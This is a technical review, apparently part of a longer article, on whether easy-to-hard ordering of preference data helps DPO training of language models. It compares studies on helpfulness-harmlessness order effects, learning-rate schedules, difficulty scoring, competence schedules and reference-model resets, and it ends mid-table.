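Preference data could contain similar conflicts. One group of raters might favour brief answers and another long ones, with nothing in the prompt to show whose taste applies. If developers train on each group's data in turn, the result with mathematics suggests that the model will favour the last group's taste. But Chen and colleagues didn't test preference data. They trained models to reproduce single solutions to mathematics problems, without rejected responses or a reference model, and they deliberately built every conflict that produced the effect.

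### Helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders

Helpfulness and harmlessness are a natural test for preference data, because a refusal can be harmless but unhelpful. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two objectives, one after the other, in both orders, and repeated this with four datasets. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

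Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change. For each objective, the table shows accuracy immediately after training on it first, alongside accuracy at the end of all training for each order of training.

| Dataset and objective | Trained first, before the other stage | Trained first, at the end | Trained last, at the end |
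|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| HelpSteer2, verbose | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2, coherent | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback, follows instructions | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback, honest | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

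The later training stage often undid part of the earlier one. Helpfulness in HH-RLHF fell by 10.7 points during training on harmlessness. The pairs the model had been most confident about lost the most. In UltraFeedback, where answers that follow instructions also tend to be honest, the later stage improved both objectives.

But the final results are similar in both orders. The largest gap is 3.8 points, and harmlessness ended slightly higher when it came first. In HH-RLHF, the objective trained last also ended well below the level it reached when trained alone. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from teaching both objectives rather than from which came last. Bhandari and colleagues used one random seed, so the small gaps between orders could easily be noise.

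The average reward margin can hide this kind of damage. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin for helpfulness nearly doubled during training on harmlessness, while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Large gains on some pairs can raise the average even if most changes are losses.

Bhandari and colleagues also looked for a direct conflict between the objectives by measuring the angle between their gradients. An angle of 180° would mean that training on harmlessness pushed the model in exactly the opposite direction to training on helpfulness. The measured angles averaged between 88° and 91°, which suggests that the model drifted away from the earlier objective without being pushed directly against it. The Lie bracket can be large even when two gradients are at right angles, so this finding doesn't rule out an order effect. The measurements covered only the added LoRA parameters, at five to eight points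 in each run.

Another experiment found a much stronger effect of order. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports these results for ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF:

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.46% | 77.23% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.53% | 72.29% |
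| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.07% | 62.36% |

Here each objective scored higher when it was trained last, by 18.5 points for harmlessness and 9.9 for helpfulness. Later helpfulness training erased most, but not all, of the earlier gain in harmlessness. *OrthAlign* (2025) gives a harmless rate of 46.73% before preference training. Its average scores for both orders of DPO are identical to the ones here, so the two papers probably share one set of DPO results and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

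Part of the difference from Bhandari and colleagues' results may come from the measures, since the harmless rate is based on written answers and their accuracy is based only on probabilities. A small change in those probabilities could change many answers if the model was close to choosing differently.

Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together means neither objective is trained last, but this approach has drawbacks too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) varied the mixture of the two kinds of data in steps of 10% while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Reward models trained on only one objective did much worse than chance on the other, and larger models were more robust to changes in the mixture. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on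 both objectives did not consistently match models that specialized in one.

Neither of these studies compares joint training with separate stages on the same preference pairs. Together with the DPO experiments, they suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness compete whether they are trained jointly or in stages. An easy-to-hard curriculum for a single objective should involve less competition if the easy and hard pairs reward the same qualities.

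### Later data often gets smaller steps

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces random movement in the weights as the model settles. An example near the end therefore changes the model less than it would have earlier, so a curriculum that puts hard pairs last also gives them the smallest updates.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, studied this problem in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. They sorted documents from low to high quality and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, the sorted data gave a clearly lower loss on held-out text than randomly ordered data did, but most of this advantage disappeared when the rate fell to 1/300 of its peak.

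Average scores on eight standard benchmarks followed the same pattern. When the learning rate fell steeply near the end of training, random order scored 50.56 and sorted data 50.34. The researchers also tried keeping the rate constant and averaging the model's parameters over its last few saved versions, which reduces noise without shrinking the training steps. With that method, random order scored 49.94 and sorted data 50.95.

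The best order of training data can reverse when the learning rate schedule changes. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which models continued training on web text and a fixed amount of mathematical text. Introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout, but saving it all for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after introducing the mathematics and lowering it only near the end.

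When the learning rate falls to zero, data seen slightly before the end of training may influence the final model more than data seen last. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models whose learning rate fell steadily to zero had their lowest loss on text seen slightly before the final phase, while models trained at a constant learning rate fitted the last text most closely.

These studies all concern predicting text, but the same arithmetic applies to DPO. Suppose a run trains on equal thirds of easy, medium and hard pairs, in that order, and the learning rate follows a cosine curve from its peak to zero with no warm-up. The easy pairs get 61% of the total learning rate, the medium pairs 33% and the hard pairs 6%. With random order, each group would get about a third. The size of each gradient also matters, so these shares aren't exact measures of influence.

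Under a cosine schedule, reversing the curriculum gives the hard pairs 61% of the learning rate summed over training and the easy pairs 6%. If hard-to-easy training does worse, the cause could be the order or the extra influence of the hard pairs. Starting a new cosine schedule for each stage makes the shares equal, but a staged run then differs from an ordinary one in its learning rate as well as its order. To separate these effects, researchers could compare the curriculum with random order at a constant learning rate, and also run random order with the same restarts as the staged version.

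## How an easy-to-hard preference curriculum is built

To build a curriculum, a developer first gives every preference pair a difficulty score. The developer then decides how quickly to move from easy pairs to hard ones, and whether to replace the reference model along the way. Each of these choices can affect the final model in ways that have nothing to do with order.

### Scoring difficulty

The easiest score to get is the rating gap, because many datasets already include the judge's ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* to sort two public datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller one from Argilla. About half the pairs in each had a gap below 1. With so many small gaps, minor errors in the ratings can change much of the order, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be noisy. The rating gap also gives the same order for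 every model, although a pair that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, instead measured how long a model takes to learn a pair. A pair's learned step is the earliest training step after which its scaled margin stays above 0.4, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 60% probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. The researchers trained four models on ten subsets of the data each, and tracked 300 pairs left out of training. The models learned these pairs in a similar order from run to run, so some pairs seem to be harder than others however the data is shuffled.

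Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore used a substitute, the held-out DPO loss:

1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves, and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Calculate each model's loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

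This average correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93 in all four models, but computing it requires six extra training runs. The starting model's DPO loss can't be used to order the pairs because it is the same for every pair.

Kumar and colleagues looked at what the model does before preference training. They had it answer each prompt once, then compared its answer with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair. A sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers, made the comparison possible. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as the highest value. The score is:

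cos(own answer, safe response) − cos(own answer, unsafe response)

Similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.3, which makes the pair fairly easy, while similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 give −0.3, which makes it hard. The score depends on a single randomly sampled answer, so sampling another could move a pair up or down the order. The encoder also processes only the first 256 tokens and responds to topic as well as attitude, so a refusal that discusses a dangerous subject at length might look similar to a harmful answer.

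Each of these scores ranks pairs on a single scale, but a pair can be hard in two ways. The responses may be almost equally good, or the prompt may be difficult. A request to solve 3x = 12 and a request to prove a difficult theorem can both come with two responses of similar quality. Some curricula therefore use prompt complexity as a second scale. They start with simple prompts whose responses clearly differ in quality and end with complex prompts whose responses are close in quality. The developer still has to decide whether a simple prompt with close responses should come before a complex prompt with clearly different ones.

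### Label errors that look like difficulty

Difficulty scores often rank the same pairs differently. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into three groups by held-out loss and found that the rating gaps in the three groups overlapped heavily. Response length and the scores of a separate reward model did not reliably predict the loss either. Two teams could therefore both train "from easy to hard" on the same dataset and use very different orders.

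In the three pairs from the Argilla dataset with the lowest held-out loss, the rejected responses are childish babble full of giggling and bouncing, while the chosen ones answer plainly. One of the pairs with the highest loss has a multiple-choice question about applying for World Cup tickets. The rejected response is "Yes," and the chosen one is a gushing paragraph that begins "Oh my gosh!" and never picks an option. Pairs around the 60th percentile have correct labels but require skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino.

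A preference pair can have a high held-out loss because the distinction is hard to learn, or because the label is wrong and the model has correctly learned the opposite from other pairs. If a curriculum puts mislabeled pairs last, the final stage of training teaches the model the wrong preferences.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the hardest pairs harmed their models because they were mislabeled. They swapped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, but performance still fell. This is good evidence that most of those pairs were not mislabeled. It doesn't rule out harm from a mislabeled minority, because swapping every label also makes the correct labels wrong.

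Label errors affect the other scores differently. When the ratings determine the labels, the rating gap can't be negative, and a judge that is confidently wrong creates a pair that looks easy. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the similarity score. Kumar and colleagues started with models that had their safety training removed and gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the prompts in each safety benchmark. A harmful answer usually resembles the unsafe response. If that response is mistakenly labeled "chosen", the pair will look easy and the model will train on it in the first stage. This made it especially important that the researchers filtered out bad labels before scoring the pairs.

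### Setting the pace

The simplest way to use the scores is to sort the pairs once and train on them in that order. Gao and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both did this, but their full methods, Selective DPO and MixDPO respectively, also treat the hard pairs differently. Selective DPO leaves out the hardest half of UltraFeedback. For pairs with a rating gap below 0.5, MixDPO switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. Comparing either full method with ordinary DPO therefore tests more than the order of the data.

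Sorting also fills each batch with pairs of similar difficulty, so the model might forget the easy pairs while it trains on hard ones. Gao and colleagues tried adding some randomly chosen pairs to every batch, but this did no better than plain sorting.

A coarser approach divides the data into buckets and shuffles the pairs inside each one. Curri-DPO works this way. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, started with prompts that each had four responses, ranked from R1 (best) to R4 (worst) by GPT-4 or by people. They made three pairs from each prompt:

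| Stage | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1, easy | R1 | R4 |
| 2, medium | R1 | R3 |
| 3, hard | R1 | R2 |

Every stage uses the same prompts, so the later stages add only new comparisons. Ordinary DPO often uses only one pair per prompt, so a fair comparison with the curriculum would have to train it on all three pairs. The second-best response, R2, appears only as a rejected response, even if it is very good. Four responses could make six pairs, including some in which R2 is chosen, but Pattnaik and colleagues found that using all six added very little.

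"Easy" here is relative to the other pairs for the same prompt, so a hard pair for one prompt can have a wider gap than an easy pair for another. If a prompt's responses score 9, 6, 4 and 2, its hard pair has a gap of 3, while the easy pair for a prompt with scores of 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5 has a gap of only 1.5. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by ranking all the pairs in the dataset together. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) describes a similar bucket method for image generators. A reward model ranks several images for the same prompt, and training starts with the pairs that differ most.

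Kumar and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven buckets, and found three the most stable. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, describe earlier work with five buckets in which the benefits depended heavily on the learning rate and the time spent in each phase.

In self-paced training, the model's progress affects what it trains on next. One version of Curri-DPO ranks pairs by the difference between the probabilities the reference model gives the two responses, so the ranking can change when the reference model changes between stages. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a more direct approach, in which regular tests on separate data determine how much of the training set is available to the model. This is closer to a percentile schedule, where the animal's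 recent performance sets the standard. Kumar and colleagues also tailored the order to each model, but they scored the pairs only once, before training.

### The competence schedule

Platanios and colleagues developed a smoother way to introduce hard examples. Training begins with a small pool of the easiest examples, and the pool grows until it contains the whole dataset. At step t, the share of the dataset in the pool is:

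c(t) = √[(1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²]

Here c₀ is the share of the dataset available for training at the start, and T is the step at which all of it is available. If c₀ is 0.1, about half the dataset is available by step T/4 and 71% by step T/2.

As the pool grows, each example in it becomes less likely to appear in a batch. To give the model enough time with new examples, Platanios and colleagues made the pool grow at a rate inversely proportional to its size, dc/dt = P/c. Solving this gives c² = 2Pt + c₀², and setting c(T) = 1 gives the square-root formula above. They call c(t) the model's "competence", but in this formula it depends only on the step number, so the pool grows on the same schedule whether the model is learning well or badly.

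The schedule also changes how often the model sees each example. At any step, every example in the pool is equally likely to be drawn. But the model sees easy examples more often overall, because they are in the pool for longer, including when the pool is small and each example is more likely to be drawn.

We can calculate the size of this effect when c₀ is close to 0. Let d be an example's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let s = t/T. The pool contains a fraction √s of the dataset, so the example enters when s = d². From then on, its chance of being drawn is 1/√s times what it would be if the whole dataset were available. Integrating this from s = d² to s = 1 gives 2(1 − d), the ratio of the example's expected draws under the curriculum to its expected draws if the whole dataset were available from the start.

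| Difficulty rank d | Share of the schedule completed when it enters | Times seen, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

The easiest tenth of the data gets 19% of the draws and the hardest tenth gets 1%, so the schedule partly filters out hard examples as well as delaying them.

Platanios and colleagues reduced this bias by continuing to train after the whole dataset became available. They set T to roughly the time an ordinary run needed to reach 90% of its final translation score. Kumar and colleagues set T to the length of a whole training stage, so the hardest pairs became available only at the end. Their stages had enough steps to show each pair five times on average. If pairs were drawn uniformly from those available, the easiest would appear about ten times, and about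 a tenth of all pairs would never appear.

Splitting the data into stages, each with its own schedule, limits the bias toward easy pairs. The hardest third of the pairs gets only a ninth of the draws under a single schedule for the whole dataset, but a third of them with three equal stages. The hardest pairs within each stage still appear rarely.

The number of times a pair appears is only a rough guide to its influence. DPO gives less weight to easy pairs once their margins are large, which partly offsets their repetition. A falling learning rate instead adds to the effect of repetition. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the schedule, a pair at rank 0.9 appears 20% as often as the average pair but receives about 4% of the average pair's total learning rate.

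A competence schedule shows easy pairs more often than hard ones, which could explain its benefit even if the order has no effect. A good control would show each pair as often as the schedule does, but in random order. If the control did just as well, the benefit would come from seeing more easy pairs and fewer hard ones.

### Replacing the reference model

Staged methods such as Curri-DPO usually replace the reference model at the end of each stage with a copy of the model they have just trained. The next stage measures change from that copy. Kumar and colleagues explain that this lets each stage focus on its own pairs instead of relearning what earlier stages taught.

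Replacing the reference model also changes the strength of the training signal. Suppose the first stage has raised a pair's scaled margin to 4, which reduces its weight to 0.018. Once the trained model becomes the reference, the margin returns to 0 and the weight to 0.5. The model's probabilities have not changed, but the next update from that pair will be about 28 times as strong, other things being equal. The reset also affects pairs the model hasn't trained on yet, because training on easy pairs may already have raised their margins.

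The reset can also weaken a useful signal. If earlier training pushed a pair's margin down to −4, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.982, which helps the model correct the mistake. After a reset, the pair's weight is only 0.5.

Replacing the reference model also lets the final model move further from where it began, because each stage penalizes movement away from the latest reference, not total distance from the original model. By the formula behind DPO, an ideal first stage gives each response a probability proportional to q × exp(reward/β), where q is the response's probability under the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. If that model becomes the next reference and the rewards stay the same, the next stage multiplies by exp(reward/β) again. After three stages, the probability is proportional to q × exp(3 × reward/β), the same result as a single stage with β divided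 by three.

If three stages with a β of 0.1 all used the same pairs and reached the ideal result, they would resemble one stage with a β of about 0.033, which limits how far the model can move much less. Real stages use different pairs and stop before reaching the ideal result, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. Ordinary DPO with a smaller β is therefore a useful comparison for any staged method.

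Kumar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their staged model's preference for safe responses over unsafe ones jumped at the start of each new stage and ended about 2.5 times as strong as under ordinary DPO. They measured this preference without the reference model, so the jumps reflect changes in the trained model itself. They attribute the jumps to a fresh signal from harder pairs, but resetting the weights could also cause them. For one of the three models, they cut each stage from five passes through the data to four because the longer training slightly reduced quality. They attribute this reduction to over-optimizing the preferences, a known risk when a model moves too far from its starting point.

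### The staged method from start to finish

Staged-Competence, the method from Kumar and colleagues, combines buckets, the competence schedule and reference updates:

1. Have the starting model answer every prompt, and score each pair by comparing that answer with the safe and unsafe responses.
2. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal buckets.
3. Use a copy of the starting model as the reference model.
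4. Train on the easiest bucket with DPO. Draw each batch only from the part of the bucket that the competence schedule has opened.
5. At the end of the stage, make a copy of the trained model the new reference model.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the medium bucket, then train on the hard bucket in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues compared this with four other methods that use only some of its components:

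| Method | Stages | Replaces the reference model | Order of pairs within a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1 | No | Random |
| Sequential | 1 | No | Sorted from easy to hard |
| Sqrt-Competence | 1 | No | Competence schedule |
| Curri-DPO | 3 | Yes | Random |
| Staged-Competence | 3 | Yes | Competence schedule |

The version of Curri-DPO in this table uses the stages and reference updates from Pattnaik and colleagues, but not their method of making three pairs from each prompt.

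Comparing Sequential with Standard DPO best isolates the effect of order, because neither method has stages, reference updates or a growing pool. The table has no method that replaces the reference model twice but divides the pairs into buckets at random, so it's impossible to tell how much of a staged method's benefit comes from the order of the buckets and how much from the reference updates.

### Closer to discrimination training than to shaping

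Curri-DPO keeps R1 as the chosen response throughout training and changes only the rejected response, which becomes better and harder to tell from R1. This differs from shaping, where the behaviour that earns a reward changes as training progresses, as it did for Skinner's pigeon.

Curri-DPO is much more like teaching an animal to tell two things apart than like shaping its behavior. In discrimination experiments, some of Terrace's pigeons and Lawrence's rats faced contrasts that narrowed during training. The easy-to-hard effect found in this kind of training is therefore better evidence about Curri-DPO than the success of shaping is.

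A version of Curri-DPO closer to shaping would improve the chosen response at each stage. It would train the model to favour R3 over R4, then R2 over R3, and finally R1 over R2. Early stages would reinforce responses that later stages no longer rewarded, as in animal training.

Staged-Competence also resembles shaping because it starts with the prompts on which the model's own answers are already closest to the safe responses, much as a trainer starts with what an animal already does. But even in the first stage, the chosen responses are finished answers from a fixed dataset.

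## What ordering did for answer quality and reasoning

Most tests of preference curricula measure answer quality by having a judge, usually another model, pick the better of two answers to the same request. The early results were mixed. In 2024, Pattnaik and colleagues reported that Curri-DPO beat ordinary DPO, but Gao and colleagues point out that Curri-DPO also relied on extra pairs and reference updates. Also in 2024, Kim and Lee sorted examples by prompt length and by a score based on the model's attention, and found no clear benefit.

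Later experiments came closer to changing only the order, but their results seem to conflict. In one, most of the improvement came from leaving out the hard pairs. In another, dividing training into stages helped only when the stages went from easy to hard.

### Leaving out the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues compared three versions of DPO:

- all the pairs in random order
- all the pairs, sorted from easy to hard by held-out loss
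- only the easiest pairs, in random order (half of UltraFeedback, or 60% of the Argilla dataset)

The researchers trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three random seeds. They used AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday requests, to test copies saved during training. A reward model compared each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. The researchers tuned the learning rate for random order and reused it for the other two versions, so the tuning did not favour the curriculum.

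Training on the easier pairs beat random order with all four models and both datasets. The sorted pairs and the shuffled easy pairs gave similar results, so Gao and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from leaving out hard pairs. Halfway through UltraFeedback, a sorted run has covered the same pairs as the shuffled easy run, so comparing the two at that point is close to a test of order alone.

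The second half of the sorted run tests another idea behind curricula, that easy examples prepare a model for hard ones. By then the models had trained on all the easy pairs, but the hard pairs still made them worse. Gao and colleagues put the loss in win rate on UltraFeedback at 9.4%.

They looked for the cause of the decline using Mistral 7B and the Argilla data. Their label-swapping and mixed-batch tests suggested that neither mislabelling nor forgetting was the main cause. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither reduced the decline nor delayed it.

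The remaining explanation was that the hard pairs were beyond the models' capacity. To test this, the researchers trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on different shares of the sorted Argilla data. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs. However, a larger share of the data also means more training steps, so the larger models may just have been able to train for longer before getting worse. Training every model for the same number of steps on different shares of the data would separate the two explanations.

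Difficulty also depended somewhat on the model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on an order worked out with 3-billion-parameter models improved, but slightly less than it did with its own order.

Selective DPO, which combines this filtering with sorting, had higher win rates than ordinary DPO under AlpacaEval 2's standard procedure: 28.9% versus 12.5% for Mistral 7B, and 25.3% versus 15.5% for Llama 3 8B.

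Leaving out half the data lowered one model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the method discarding many hard pairs, which often involve mathematics, and partly to the model often giving the right answer in a conversational style instead of the format the test requires. The other three models' scores changed by less than two points from their levels before preference training.

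### Using a different loss for the hard pairs

Pang and colleagues also found that hard pairs work badly with DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each level and trained Llama 3 8B on each set. The larger the gaps, the better the model did. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

The MixDPO method sorts the pairs and switches to supervised fine-tuning for the last 7,387. These pairs make up about 12% of the data and have a rating gap below 0.5. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.7% with MixDPO and 16.8% with ordinary DPO.

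That comparison changes both the order and the loss. The ordinary DPO model also came from a different project, SimPO, which used its own training settings. Pang and colleagues therefore tested the parts of their method separately. When they used DPO for all the pairs, sorting them beat random order. Adding supervised fine-tuning on the hard pairs then improved the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers, but had little effect on the uncorrected win rate.

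The benefit of sorting seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' conclusion, but the learning rate could explain it. Pang and colleagues used a cosine schedule by default. If one such schedule covers the whole run and falls to zero, the last 12% of the steps get only about 0.3% of the total learning rate. Sorting puts the hardest 12% of pairs in those steps, which nearly discards them, whereas in random order they would get about 12% of the total. The hardest half of the pairs would get about 18% when sorted and 50% in random order.

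MixDPO's results were also sensitive to small changes. Raising the rating-gap threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the win rate from 36.7% to 2.6%, well below the model's 10.2% before preference training. Swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, to imitate rating errors, lowered the win rate only to 30.3%. But the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 9.4%.

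### The same stages in random order

Dual-difficulty training, a method presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, included a control with stages but no progression from easy to hard. The method ranks pairs on two scales of difficulty instead of one. These are its results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding requests:

| Training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Random stages | 34.5 |
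| Standard DPO | 35.2 |
| Stages ordered on one scale | 38.5 |
| Stages ordered on two scales | 41.2 |

Training in random stages did no better than standard DPO, so dividing training into stages didn't help by itself. Compared with the random stages, ordering on one scale added 4.0 points and ordering on two scales added 6.7. This comparison is better evidence that order matters than Curri-DPO's original results, which had no random-stage control.

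Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, which limits what can be concluded from these differences. If each prompt were an independent win or loss, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for a score in this range and about 3 points for the difference between two scores. By that estimate, the 4.0-point gain could easily be luck, while the 6.7-point gain is a little over twice the standard error. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but differences between training runs add noise that this estimate leaves out.

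### Reversing the order

If easy pairs prepare a model for hard ones, training from hard to easy should do worse. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, using reward models instead of DPO. They trained each reward model on a curriculum, then used that reward model to train a language model by ordinary reinforcement learning.

They controlled difficulty by the way they produced the responses:

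1. In the easiest pairs, the researchers prompted the model to write one good response and one bad one.
2. The next two stages paired an ordinary response with one that the researchers had prompted to be bad, and then with one they had prompted to be good.
3. The hardest pairs contained two ordinary responses, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose between them.

Each of the four stages used a quarter of the prompts. The researchers then tried the stages in three orders, using the same kinds of pairs each time. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the final model's answer to the untrained model's:

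| Model and task | Easy to hard | Stages in random order | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 92% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemma 2B, helpfulness | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Gemma 2B, summarization | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmlessness | 93% | 86% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | 95% | 87% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B, summarization | 92% | 85% | 81% |

Easy-to-hard ordering beat hard-to-easy ordering by 10 to 13 points in every row. Lin and colleagues do not give the spread between runs for this comparison, but in their main results it was between 1 and 4 points over five runs, so the difference is probably real.

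It's less clear that easy-to-hard stages beat ordinary shuffling, because this comparison has no run with all the pairs mixed together. Stages in random order still train the model on one kind of pair at a time. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training in separate blocks did worse than mixing, so the middle column may be a weak baseline.

The benefit could also come from which pairs the reward model saw last. During reinforcement learning, it scores ordinary responses from the language model. The hardest pairs consist entirely of such responses, so an easy-to-hard curriculum ends with the pairs most like what the reward model will score later. The reversed curriculum ends with responses written to be obviously good or bad. A run that mixed the first three stages and ended with the hardest pairs would show whether the progression itself matters.

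The choice of pairs mattered too. Lin and colleagues applied three other curriculum methods, which had used only pairs of ordinary responses, to the full mixture of easy, intermediate and hard pairs. Nearly all the win rates rose, by up to five points, and the differences between the methods shrank. Comparing the full method with conventional training therefore measures the combined effect of better data and order.

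### Reasoning and pretraining

Researchers can set the difficulty of artificial reasoning problems exactly, whereas in preference data they have to estimate it from ratings or from a model's behaviour. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) used problems that required a chain of arithmetic steps, problems that required adding up many parts, and logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. More steps, parts or characters made a problem harder.

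The researchers trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on the easier levels and tested them on harder levels left out of training. They trained some models to copy worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers in the right format. Every curriculum had the same number of updates. The main comparison was between models trained on the difficulty levels in order and models trained on all the levels mixed together.

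Order made no consistent difference to accuracy. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 3% of the arithmetic chains with 11 or more steps. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27% with mixed training and 28% with the curriculum. Other differences went both ways. Qwen3 0.6B did better with the curriculum than without it on problems with 12 parts (82% versus 74%), but worse on problems with 15 parts (64% versus 70%). The researchers also tried hard-to-easy and partly mixed orders and got similar results. Whether a model learned by copying solutions or by reinforcement learning mattered much more.

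This is one of the cleanest tests of order, because difficulty is measured exactly and the answers are correct at every level. Like the simulated students that needed a curriculum in Tong and colleagues' work, the model here learns from rewards. But those students could get no reward from a task that was too hard, while Llama 3.2 1B already solved 39% of the hardest arithmetic chains in its training data. Mixed training also gave it easy problems from the beginning, so it could earn rewards without anyone ordering the problems.

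Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that artificial problems lack the ambiguity of real language, and that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing the final outcome. Larger models or other learning rates might also give different results.

October 2025 work on mathematical reasoning also found that whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy training worked better depended on the model and the task.

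Pretraining results are more favourable to ordering. In a June 2025 experiment, ordered data beat the same data in random order, and in another from January 2026, reversing the order made results worse. Luo and colleagues also got better results from text sorted by quality, as long as the learning rate did not fall too far before training reached the best text. These experiments show that order can matter when the data stays the same. But a pretraining run usually ends while the model is still improving, so an order that only speeds up learning can leave a better final model. Preference training is much shorter and starts with a model that already writes fluently.

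### What could reconcile the results

Perhaps sorting helps when the hard examples do harm. Gao et al. and Pang et al. both found that hard pairs in UltraFeedback made DPO worse. Putting those pairs last reduces their influence if the learning rate is falling, and lets developers stop training before reaching them. In Mordig et al.'s problems, the hard examples were as correct as the easy ones, so there was less to gain from delaying them.

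This could also explain the dual-difficulty results. Random stages spread the hard pairs throughout the run, while ordered stages concentrate them at the end. If the learning rate falls over the run, the ordered version gives the hard pairs less influence, even though it uses all of them. The higher score would then be an effect of order, but it wouldn't show that the model had built on what it learned from easy pairs. Repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate would help separate these explanations.

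The explanation fits Lin and colleagues' results less well. Their hardest pairs probably had the least reliable labels. In a preliminary test on summaries, the Llama model that labelled those pairs made more mistakes on comparisons that people also found difficult. Yet the reward models did best when the hardest pairs came last.

"Hard" had a different meaning in that experiment, though. Each of Lin and colleagues' hard pairs consisted of two ordinary answers from the same model. Gao and colleagues' hard pairs had a high held-out loss. In some of them, the chosen response has the same gushing style as the rejected responses in the easiest pairs. Subtle comparisons can refine a preference, but pairs like these can teach the opposite of what the model has just learned. Ending on hard pairs may therefore help with one dataset and hurt with another.

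The order of preference data may therefore have a real effect, mostly in staged training, but the results give stronger support for choosing suitable pairs. The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who got most of the benefit by training on easy pairs in shuffled order, without a curriculum.

### Why a judge's approval is weak evidence about values

Even a reliable gain on AlpacaEval 2 would show only that a judge liked the answers better. Length can have a large effect on that judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. Pang and colleagues later trained Selective DPO again and scored it with a newer judge, GPT-4.1. The table compares their win rates with the original ones:

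| Model and measure | DPO, original | Selective DPO, original | DPO, new judge | Selective DPO, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% | 16.8% | 30.4% |
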